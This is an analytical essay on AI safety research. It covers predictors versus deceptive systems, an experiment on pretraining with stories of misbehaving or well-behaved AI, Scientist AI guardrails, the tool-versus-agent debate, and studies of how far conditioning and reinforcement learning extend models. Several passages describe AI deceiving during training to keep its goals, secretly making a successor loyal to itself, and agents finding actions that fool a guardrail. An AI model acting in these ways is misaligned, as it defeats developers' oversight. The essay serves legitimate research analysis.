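All of this assumes that training produces a system that only predicts. A system with some other goal might predict well during training to keep that goal from being changed, then behave differently afterward. Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely for predictors than for most other systems, because prediction is a simple goal. Once a model represents the world well, "output what comes next" takes very little extra information to specify, much less than "satisfy human preferences" does. The more complex the intended goal, the more of an advantage a deceptive system with a simple goal has over a system that has the intended one.

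The camera, meaning the process that turns the world into data, complicates this argument. A model has to represent that process, and the simplest way may be to consider every possible source of the data, including simulations. A deceptive system could avoid storing a description of the camera and instead work out what to output as it runs.

Fine-tuning adds further doubt about whether a model is still just a predictor. Korbak and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces a conditioned version of the original model. Real training might instead keep the planning machinery that the model used to predict a helpful person and discard the rest of the simulation, leaving an agent that plans for itself. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that fine-tuning would produce a conditioned model, and wanted tools for inspecting models'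 internals to check.

### Training on stories about AI

A related and more easily tested idea is that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly. A model told that it is an AI assistant would then use those descriptions to predict what an AI does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

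The first model was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unfavourable portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, which removed about 9 percent of the main training text. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the training text, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems made the harmful choice in one model's documents and the good choice in the other's.

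The test had 4,174 questions, each with two answers. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Most questions came from articles, podcasts and similar sources, and the machine-written documents covered the same situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer before fine-tuning.

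| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weak. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the third model's 51 percent doesn't show an overall preference for misbehaviour, and the added documents had no effect on the textbook questions. The filtered model's lower rates are better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI affects a model's answers. But filtering also removed much of what the model could have learned about AI, so its answers may partly reflect ignorance. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

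Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fourth model chose the harmful answer to 9 percent of the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the first. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also chose the harmful answer less often than the first, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to train away.

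This supports the idea that the description "AI assistant" prompts behaviour learned from text about AI. It also suggests a safeguard that takes little compute, because adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of training before fine-tuning gave most of the benefit. However, models with good examples lost 2 to 4 percentage points on average on ordinary ability tests. The experiment also didn't test whether a request for superhuman research produces a malign author. Models of this size can't do such research, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting through tools.

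### What developers would have to give up

One objection to careful conditioning is that it rules out the methods likely to produce the strongest systems. Developers couldn't turn a model into an agent, have it predict a superhuman AI, or use whatever prompts worked best.

Hubinger and colleagues reply that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict text, and that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, careful developers would start from the same models as everyone else. They could also get planning without building an agent, by having the model predict what people who plan well would write. Hubinger and colleagues accept that this stops working above human-level ability, but hope that systems below that level could help researchers align the next generation.

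They admit a serious gap in this reply. Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, and the best way to divide a problem for a model may differ from a person's way. A model restricted to predicting human reasoning would lose some of that advantage. The loss probably matters more now than in 2023. Tice and colleagues note that leading laboratories now commonly use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and training aimed at reasoning. Such training can reward methods that no person would use.

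Even a careful developer couldn't keep the approach safe alone. Another company could make a reckless request of an equally capable model, and might gain a competitive advantage by doing so. Someone on the developer's own team might ask the model about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receive a prediction shaped by a malign AI. The plan therefore relies on the leading developers quickly using their models to reduce the danger from other developers' models.

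### A system that estimates what is true

A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that somebody wrote it, not whether it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would treat the sentence as evidence with several possible causes, including the writer's mistakes and motives. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the idea.

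The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaged over those theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the world model to the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and the inference machine to the large network needed to play well. Once the system had learned the rules of some part of the world, it could generate its own examples to train the inference machine.

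The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Aguirre's similar list has generality in place of goals. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could do nothing except report probabilities. For a given question, world model and body of data, there is one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for its effects. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, users could ask about a hypothetical world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

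One intended use is as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, and an action has a 40 percent chance of causing serious harm under one theory and no chance under the other. The system would estimate the risk at 20 percent, and a guardrail with a 1 percent limit would block the action. An ordinary network might settle on the harmless theory and allow the action. Cohen and colleagues thought an optimizer could exploit this kind of uncertainty, but a guardrail would treat it as a reason to block the action. Too much uncertainty would block useful actions as well.

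Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used the proposal's main methods only on short theories in particular fields. In theory, perfect training yields a single correct answer, but a real network would only approximate it. An agent searching for actions that the guardrail will approve might find ones it misjudges, much as an attacker finds images that fool a classifier. Bengio and colleagues respond that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, with extra defences while it runs. A guardrail for a superhuman agent would therefore have to be superhuman too.

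The near-term version would also start from an existing language model, so it might inherit habits learned from imitating people. The long-term version would avoid that, but because it searches widely over theories, it resembles the predictors that Hubinger and colleagues thought vulnerable to anthropic capture. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for simple theories to favour honest ones without hidden agendas. It seems to me a separate question whether that preference would also exclude theories involving simulations.

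The design also would not prevent misuse. Somebody could ask the model how to make a biological weapon, or run it in a loop to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of the model to screen questions and answers, but say that technical measures would need support from laws and treaties.

### Models with no authors to infer

A model trained on protein structures also infers hidden causes, but they are physical and biological. Asked for an unusually heat-resistant protein, it might in effect infer that the protein comes from a microbe in a hot spring. If the request goes far beyond the data, the protein probably won't work. It could also be toxic, but it wouldn't be an attempt at manipulation, because the model has no representation of an author who might want to deceive the reader.

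Training a model only on narrow data doesn't by itself make it safe, since a model trained only on code could still learn to write hidden backdoors. A chess model may learn that the strongest games come from computers, but this is harmless because the model can only produce moves. The risk depends on whether agents produced the data and whether the output gives a simulated agent a way to do damage.

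Self-fulfilling predictions can also arise in a narrow field. Any share-price forecast can move the market if enough people trade on it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's rain. But to choose a forecast for its effect, a model would need to represent the forecast's readers and how they respond, and a model trained only on past prices has little opportunity to learn that. Anthropic capture likewise requires a model that can represent simulations and the AI systems running them.

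These hazards therefore tend to grow with the breadth of the training data, mainly because broad data contains more agents, more AI systems and more about the model's own situation. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that narrow systems might be safe even as agents if their abilities are limited enough, though they warn that several such systems could collude. It is difficult to substitute a narrow model for a general one, however, because predicting a good researcher requires much of the same broad data.

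## Whether agents would displace systems built as tools

When a system only answers questions, a person still decides what to do with the answers. Much of the safety of such systems depends on that person, but customers may prefer a system that doesn't need one. The debate over whether agents would displace tools mixes a technical claim, that tools can do the work people want done, with a competitive claim, that people will choose tools even when agents are on sale. Tools could do the work well enough and still lose to agents, or fall short and survive because the law forbids agents.

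### Why tools might be enough

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for assuming that any AGI would be an agent. His example, reprinted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and stops, and the driver can ignore the suggestion. In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving the execution out.

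The argument assumes that a program can calculate the best action without taking it, and can report the result without optimizing the report for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software worked this way or could, so he took it as the default picture of AGI. He was less sure that intelligence always consists of listing actions and scoring them before doing anything. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and a person could decide whether to do so.

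Karnofsky's tool could be a single machine that is good at everything. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) instead proposed comprehensive AI services, a collection of AI systems that each perform a task for people. One of those tasks is developing new services. A collection that can produce a service for any new task is generally intelligent as a whole, even if none of its parts is. Drexler distinguished learning from competence, since developers can keep improving a translation system that only translates. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any program rewriting itself. He allowed for agents with bounded tasks, but he argued that general agents would "offer no compelling value" and that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

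Drexler had expected specialized systems for specialized jobs, but a single general language model could translate, summarize and write code. After the release of GPT-4, he still thought the services model described the world well, because developers adapt general models to focused roles. He conceded that these models weakened his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build than services. He also thought people would probably build such agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

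Aguirre argues that tools can give people almost everything they want because the world already has experts. In his view, physicists and medical researchers need better instruments rather than machines that replace them. He adds that people have barely begun to use current AI, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those that generate images or make scientific predictions, are already fairly narrow. Developers could combine such systems with ordinary software to build a system that has general abilities but that people can still monitor internally. If part of the combined system acted autonomously, he would want a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Mathematical proof might provide one, but at present only for short programs and simple properties.

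He admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI. He thinks the delay is worth it because people could still build AGI once they knew how to do so safely, and almost everyone would benefit. Whether almost everyone would benefit depends on how long the wait is, since some people would die of diseases that AGI might have cured.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept more AI autonomy than Karnofsky did. They argue against having a person approve every action, because the person either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would control AI with the methods engineers use for other machinery, such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit.

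The case for control in *AI as Normal Technology* assumes that AI won't be much more capable than people using AI, that it will spread through important work over decades, as electricity did, and that organizations will trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on minor ones. The paper predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disputes both predictions. If AI became much better at persuasion, the people operating the controls would be an obvious weak point. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control would be enough without alignment.

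"Tool AI" can therefore mean a general system that never acts, a system for one task, or any system that people reliably control. An objection to one may not apply to the others.

### Speed, and the choice of what to learn

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes the best-known objection, that agents would be both cheaper to use and more intelligent. The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Keeping a person involved therefore slows the work proportionally more as the tool gets faster. Suppose a machine takes 60 minutes to do an analysis and a person takes 5 minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval would speed up the work by only 8 percent. If the machine becomes 100 times faster, the analysis takes 36 seconds, and dropping the 5-minute approval would make the work more than nine times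 as fast.

The person using a tool may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because speed matters so much. They argue that speed matters less in most work, and that where it is critical, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part, within tight limits, and leave people in charge of the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that people must give up control altogether. But they concede that people won't approve each step, so their argument supports supervised agents more than tools in Karnofsky's sense.

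Gwern also makes the less familiar claim that agents would be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a model has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to the nearest degree. It would need roughly 1,000 experiments at random temperatures, but only 10 if it could choose the temperatures, because it could start at 500, check whether the sample melted, and halve the range each time. In favourable cases like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

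AlphaGo shows the same advantage. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led it to positions that weren't in the records. In the LessWrong thread's video-game recordings, random button-pressing never produced a success to learn from. Self-play avoids this problem because an agent can make a little progress, learn from it and try again from there.

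Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions. Gwern's condition is that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. However, the proof doesn't show how large any advantage would be, and someone whose tool already works well enough may not care about it.

The main weakness of the intelligence argument is that many of Gwern's "actions" happen inside a computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine more closely, how long to compute, and which training example to use next. A system can do all of these and still return an answer and stop, and Drexler's services could use them too. The argument does show that good tools will make many decisions, but also that a system needs to act in the world only when the data has to come from the world, as with laboratory experiments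 or robot movements. Even then, a person could carry out the experiments a tool recommends, though this would bring back the delay.

Language models are also evidence against this part of the argument, because they acquired very broad abilities from a fixed collection of text. Gwern responds that the text records what people do, so a model that learns to imitate the text also learns to imitate agents. If that is right, language models weaken the claim that systems must act to learn, but give more reason to worry that a tool can easily become an agent.

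### The search inside a planning tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that the calculating and reporting Karnofsky described were as simple as they sounded. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he pointed out that even a route planner can't check every route. A planner for harder problems would need shortcuts, and its answers would depend on which plans those shortcuts made easy to find. People might also be unable to check its answers. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted.

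Requiring the tool to explain itself raises the question of what the explanation should optimize. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a forum commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies, so the forecast is accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

People can often test an answer they don't understand, which partly answers this objection. For example, a laboratory can make a proposed protein and see what it does. Testing works much less well for a plan that people can carry out only once.

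Yudkowsky took the objection further in a 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, which Scott Alexander recounts on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Both assumed that superhuman AI might come soon and could destroy the world. They also largely accepted that whoever built it first would have to use it to stop others from building a dangerous version. Yudkowsky's examples of how to do this included a plan for tiny machines that would melt the specialized chips AI needs. They debated whether a tool could produce such a plan safely.

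Ngo suggested a planner that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan that would work in that situation. It would consider only hypothetical situations and wouldn't try to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was conceivable and might be somewhat safer. But somebody could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical, and the plan would then work in the real world. He thought the danger lay in the planning itself and that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from a system that carries out its own plans.

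The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about rare conditions. Very few possible plans achieve a very difficult goal, and a search that selects for success alone may choose one that works by deceiving or harming people. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a participant similarly says that the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people are wrong to look for it in the AI that decides and acts.

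Ngo replied that developers could train the planner to give only the outline of a plan, which might leave less room for anything harmful to the people carrying it out. He didn't think the helpful and harmful parts could be separated, but he thought the helpful part might be much larger. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only the good part. An outline is easier to read, but somebody still has to fill in the details, and nobody knows how to do that for the chip-melting machines.

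Alexander found Drexler's case for tools convincing until he read Yudkowsky's objection. He also notes that tools have a good record. In 1979 the writer Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat the best chess players would be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. Chess programs have since far surpassed people without becoming able to do philosophy.

Chess also suggests a limit to Yudkowsky's argument. Like AlphaGo, a chess program searches for a way to win, but its plans contain only moves. Powerful search is dangerous when the plans can include almost any action in the world. The argument is therefore strongest against the use Yudkowsky and Ngo were discussing, where a general tool produces a world-changing plan that nobody can check. It is much weaker against a tool that produces a driving route or a protein for laboratory testing, which is closer to what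 most customers want.

### A sampler in a loop

For a language model, the extra code that Yudkowsky had in mind is a short loop. Suppose the model gives a probability P(a given g, h) to each possible next action a, where g is a goal and h is a history of earlier actions and their results. The loop then does the following:

1. Put the goal and the history in the prompt.
2. Draw an action from the model.
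3. Carry out the action with a tool, such as a web browser or a command line.
4. Add the action and its result to the history, then return to step 1 unless the action was "finished".

If the goal is to repair a program that prints the wrong date, the model's first action might be to run the program's tests. The result shows that one test failed and names a file. Having that result in the history makes opening the file a likely next action. The model then makes an edit and runs the tests again. They pass, and the model produces "finished".

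The prompt supplies this agent's goal, so the model inside it doesn't need one of its own. The history serves as memory, and the model has learned from its training text what a competent person would probably do next. Gwern recalled that somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line and tried to make it autonomous in June 2020, within weeks of getting access to it.

Such an agent may be too unreliable to be useful. If every action has a 1 percent chance of ruining the task, a task of 100 actions succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of "capability-reliability gap" a major barrier to useful agents. But reducing the chance of failure to 0.1 percent per action raises the success rate to 90 percent, so a modest improvement in the model can make a useless agent valuable.

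The same loop does almost nothing for AlphaFold 3. Its input describes molecules and can't express a goal such as repairing a program. Its output is an arrangement of atoms, which a browser can't execute. It can't interpret an error message, and it hasn't learned what effects actions have in the wider world. A narrow model would need to represent the goal, produce usable actions, read their results and predict their effects before a loop could make it a general agent.

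A protein-design model connected to an automated laboratory could have all four within its own field. The loop would design a protein, make it, measure it and use the measurements to design another. It would be an agent, and somebody could use it to develop a toxin, but it could only design, make and test proteins. A model trained only on code might come much closer to a general agent, because code can express many goals and computers carry out commands. How far a loop can extend a model depends more on the model's inputs and outputs than on how narrow its subject sounds. A general agent could also use a narrow model as a tool.

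A planning tool might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of everything the owner has, including the AI. A tool asked how to run a company might correctly answer that it should run the company itself. The owner could refuse, but might then lose business to a competitor who accepted the same advice.

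The best reply is that a loop also gives programmers places to put controls. They can limit which tools the model may use, require approval for risky actions and keep a readable record of every step. A predictor in a loop may therefore be one of the easier kinds of agent to supervise. This advantage could shrink if developers then train the whole loop with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever actions succeed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that.

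### What each view predicted about the market

Gwern argued that agents have a competitive advantage over tools because people want to reach a destination, and directions are only a means to that. Gwern expected customers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse, but allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change. Yudkowsky had already told Karnofsky that most software acts without asking for approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

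| View | Prediction | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AGI will work as a tool by default, as other software does | ChatGPT began as a tool, and its developer later added agents |
| Drexler | AI will spread as services for particular tasks, and general agents will add little value | General models provide many of the services, and developers are building general agents too |
| Gwern | Agents will displace tools unless they are considerably worse | Developers are moving towards agents, but many tools remain in use |
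| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI will spread over decades, and businesses will reject poorly controlled systems | It is too early to judge a prediction about decades |
| Aguirre | Without limits companies will race towards AGI, and with limits tools will still be an enormous industry | The race is under way, and nobody has tested the limits |

The direction of development favours Gwern's view that agents would outcompete tools. It is much weaker evidence that tools were inadequate, because companies may build agents to save on labour or keep up with rivals even where a tool would be enough.

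Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that markets reward control comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, became the leader in safety. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But all three companies were building agents. The example suggests that customers and regulators can favour safer agents when accidents are visible and easy to blame on a company, but it gives no reason to expect them to favour tools. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently, because its harms are hard to trace and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They leave out military AI, where Gwern thinks the pressure to remove people is especially strong.

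If competition does favour agents, making better tools won't be enough to keep people using them. Karnofsky thought the answer to a race for power was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI directly. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that, if people are going to build agents anyway, researchers might speed up work on agents and slow down work on tool-like language models. It describes a risk that these models, though largely harmless alone, will give later agents a powerful planner to use, and the aim is to make the first influential agents less capable. That would mean giving up useful tools now and bringing the dangerous systems forward, which makes sense only if agents really are unavoidable.

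## Experiments on how far conditioning reaches beyond the training data

Sampled models can outperform the people they imitate in some ways, and researchers have measured by how much in chess, gambling, design problems and mathematics. Making fewer mistakes than any one of those people is much easier for a model than doing something none of them could do. If sampled models could never do better than the people they imitate, customers would have a strong reason to prefer agents that learn by acting. AlphaGo seems to be evidence of such a limit, since it needed self-play to get past the human games it started from.

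### Weak players who make different mistakes

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included moves and results, but no board, rules or player ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

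The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the sampler favours likely outputs. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the sampler almost always choose the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models both played at a rating of around 1500, far above any player in their training data. The third didn't beat the best players in its training data at any temperature.

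This happens because lowering the temperature acts as a kind of majority vote. Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders. The model then finds the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1, 73 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.25. But if 60 percent of players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature far enough makes the model repeat it almost every time.

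Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, a model sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher, because its average score is the average of its teachers' scores. They also found that the low-temperature gains came from relatively few positions. Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

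The researchers suggest that the third model failed because its teachers' mistakes were too similar. A 1000-rated player may play roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't just random errors. The variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. However, there were only three datasets, and the measure omits most middlegame positions, which occur only once. The researchers also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

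A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025), describes two more ways a model can outperform all its teachers. It can rely on whichever teacher knows the subject, or it can combine facts that no single teacher knew together. The experiments tested both using simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. Relying on the right teacher works only if experts write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. Combining facts takes a model further beyond its training examples, but at least one teacher must still know each fact.

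### Asking for a high score

Lowering the temperature removes mistakes, but it doesn't let the user request a particular level of performance. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the model learns from records that pair each action with the total reward still to come. The user then supplies a high target reward, and the model produces the actions that usually go with it.

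*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how conditioning on an outcome can favor actions that achieved it by luck. Its example has three actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. A large gamble also has a negative average reward and never gives exactly 1.

Suppose the training data contain 100 plays of each action. Of the 150 plays that paid 1, 100 were safe and 50 were small gambles that paid off. A model asked for a payoff of 1 will therefore take the small gamble a third of the time and earn −0.17 on average, although playing safe would earn 1 every time. More data won't help, because the model has already learned the right proportions. If only the large gamble pays more than 1, a model asked for more than 1 will choose it every time.

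In Paster and colleagues' test, a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 on this problem. It scored 0.80 at Connect Four against an opponent who played partly at random, and 0.57 at the number puzzle 2048. The maximum score in both games was 1. They proved that conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it only if reaching the goal reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their remedy groups the recorded plays so that the groups carry no information about luck, then conditions on each group's average reward. This raised the three scores to 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, respectively.

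The survey also reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) that the original method finds the best policy only if chance has almost no effect on outcomes, the data covers expert behaviour, and each level of reward corresponds to one best action.

These results weaken the argument in the LessWrong thread that a perfect model, asked for a very high reward, must return a plan as good as an optimizer's. The record it returns will contain a high reward, but that reward may have depended on luck that the person following the plan can't repeat. The rarer the requested score, the larger the share of records that may have reached it by luck.

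### Designs beyond the best example

Luck matters less for a finished design, such as a molecule, because its score doesn't depend on later events. The main problem is then a shortage of good examples. Diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, can take a target score as a condition.

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) gives an upper limit on how far generated designs fall short of the target on average. The limit has three parts, which come from errors in estimating how designs relate to scores, reproducing the distribution of good designs imperfectly, and generating designs outside the region where real ones lie.

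The first part grows as the requested designs become less like those with known scores. In the simplest case, where the score rises in a straight line with a single feature, the error is proportional to the target's distance from a typical example and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scored examples. Reaching three times as far with the same error would therefore take about nine times as many examples. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) omits the separate step of estimating scores, but its limit still depends on the mismatch between the examples and the requested designs.

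A model can therefore improve on its best training example if the pattern it has learned continues beyond the data. Suppose each of five changes makes a protein a little more stable, and no training example has more than four of them. A model that has learned their separate effects can combine all five. This works if the effects keep adding up, but the fifth change might stop the protein from folding. The theory gives a limit on the error but doesn't predict where quality will start to fall, so laboratories have to make and measure the designs to find out.

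### Training on rewards or sampling more often

Reinforcement learning can also take language models beyond their examples. For mathematics and programming, developers usually have a program check each answer and reward the correct ones. The ideal result under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the base model, so in principle one could get the same answers by sampling from the base model enough times and checking each sample. In 2025 researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning does more than this in practice.

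*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01 percent, the chance of solving it at least once falls to 2.5 percent.

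The experiments covered models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

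Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school arithmetic questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training with rewards alone made existing solutions more likely without teaching new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the trained model could solve.

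If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on good answers, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to one answer that starts with token A, and 0.3 to each of two answers that start with token B. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power gives A a 16 percent chance, because B is more likely overall. Raising each whole answer's probability to the fourth power gives A a 61 percent chance, because the most likely answer starts with A.

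Nobody can calculate this distribution for every possible text, so Karan and Du approximated it. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After ten rewrites, it starts the next block. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, answered correctly with each method.

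| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The sharpened sampler nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, and beat it in programming. It also produced more varied answers, so it did better than the trained model when both had several attempts. On a typical mathematics problem, it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) has since reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

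The comparison is less favourable to sampling than it looks. Low temperature alone provided most of the gain in mathematics, and the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, which put it at a disadvantage in the other fields. The sampler's largest lead, 60 percentage points in programming with a model called Phi-3.5, arose partly because mathematics training had made that model worse at programming.

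Sharpening worked less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. With a base model of 4 billion parameters, it scored 9.6 percent on the 2024 problems and 13.8 percent on the 2025 ones, no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. Reinforcement learning reached about 23 percent on both. Sharpening also raised the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, much as the search for the most positive essay was expected to end in "good good good".

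The same researchers then let the base model write nearly all of each answer. The trained model chose a token only where the two models' first choices differed, which happened about 4 percent of the time. On 120 AIME problems, the base model alone scored 10.0 percent, the mixture 18.4 and the trained model 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2 percent. The base model could evidently write most of a correct solution, but sharpening its own probabilities didn't make it choose the few tokens that mattered.

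### Problems gained and problems lost

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues' conclusion comes from longer training. ProRL, a 2025 method, trains for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the model from which it measures KL. Its developers claim that this expands what a model can do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test of ordinary reinforcement learning in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but noted that 30 problems are few and that they hadn't tested ProRL.

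Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested a ProRL model of 1.5 billion parameters on 1,060 competition problems, with enough room for long answers. The model beat its base model when each had a few attempts, but fell behind somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. This counts against the claim that longer training stops the base model from overtaking when both get more attempts, at least for a small model doing mathematics.

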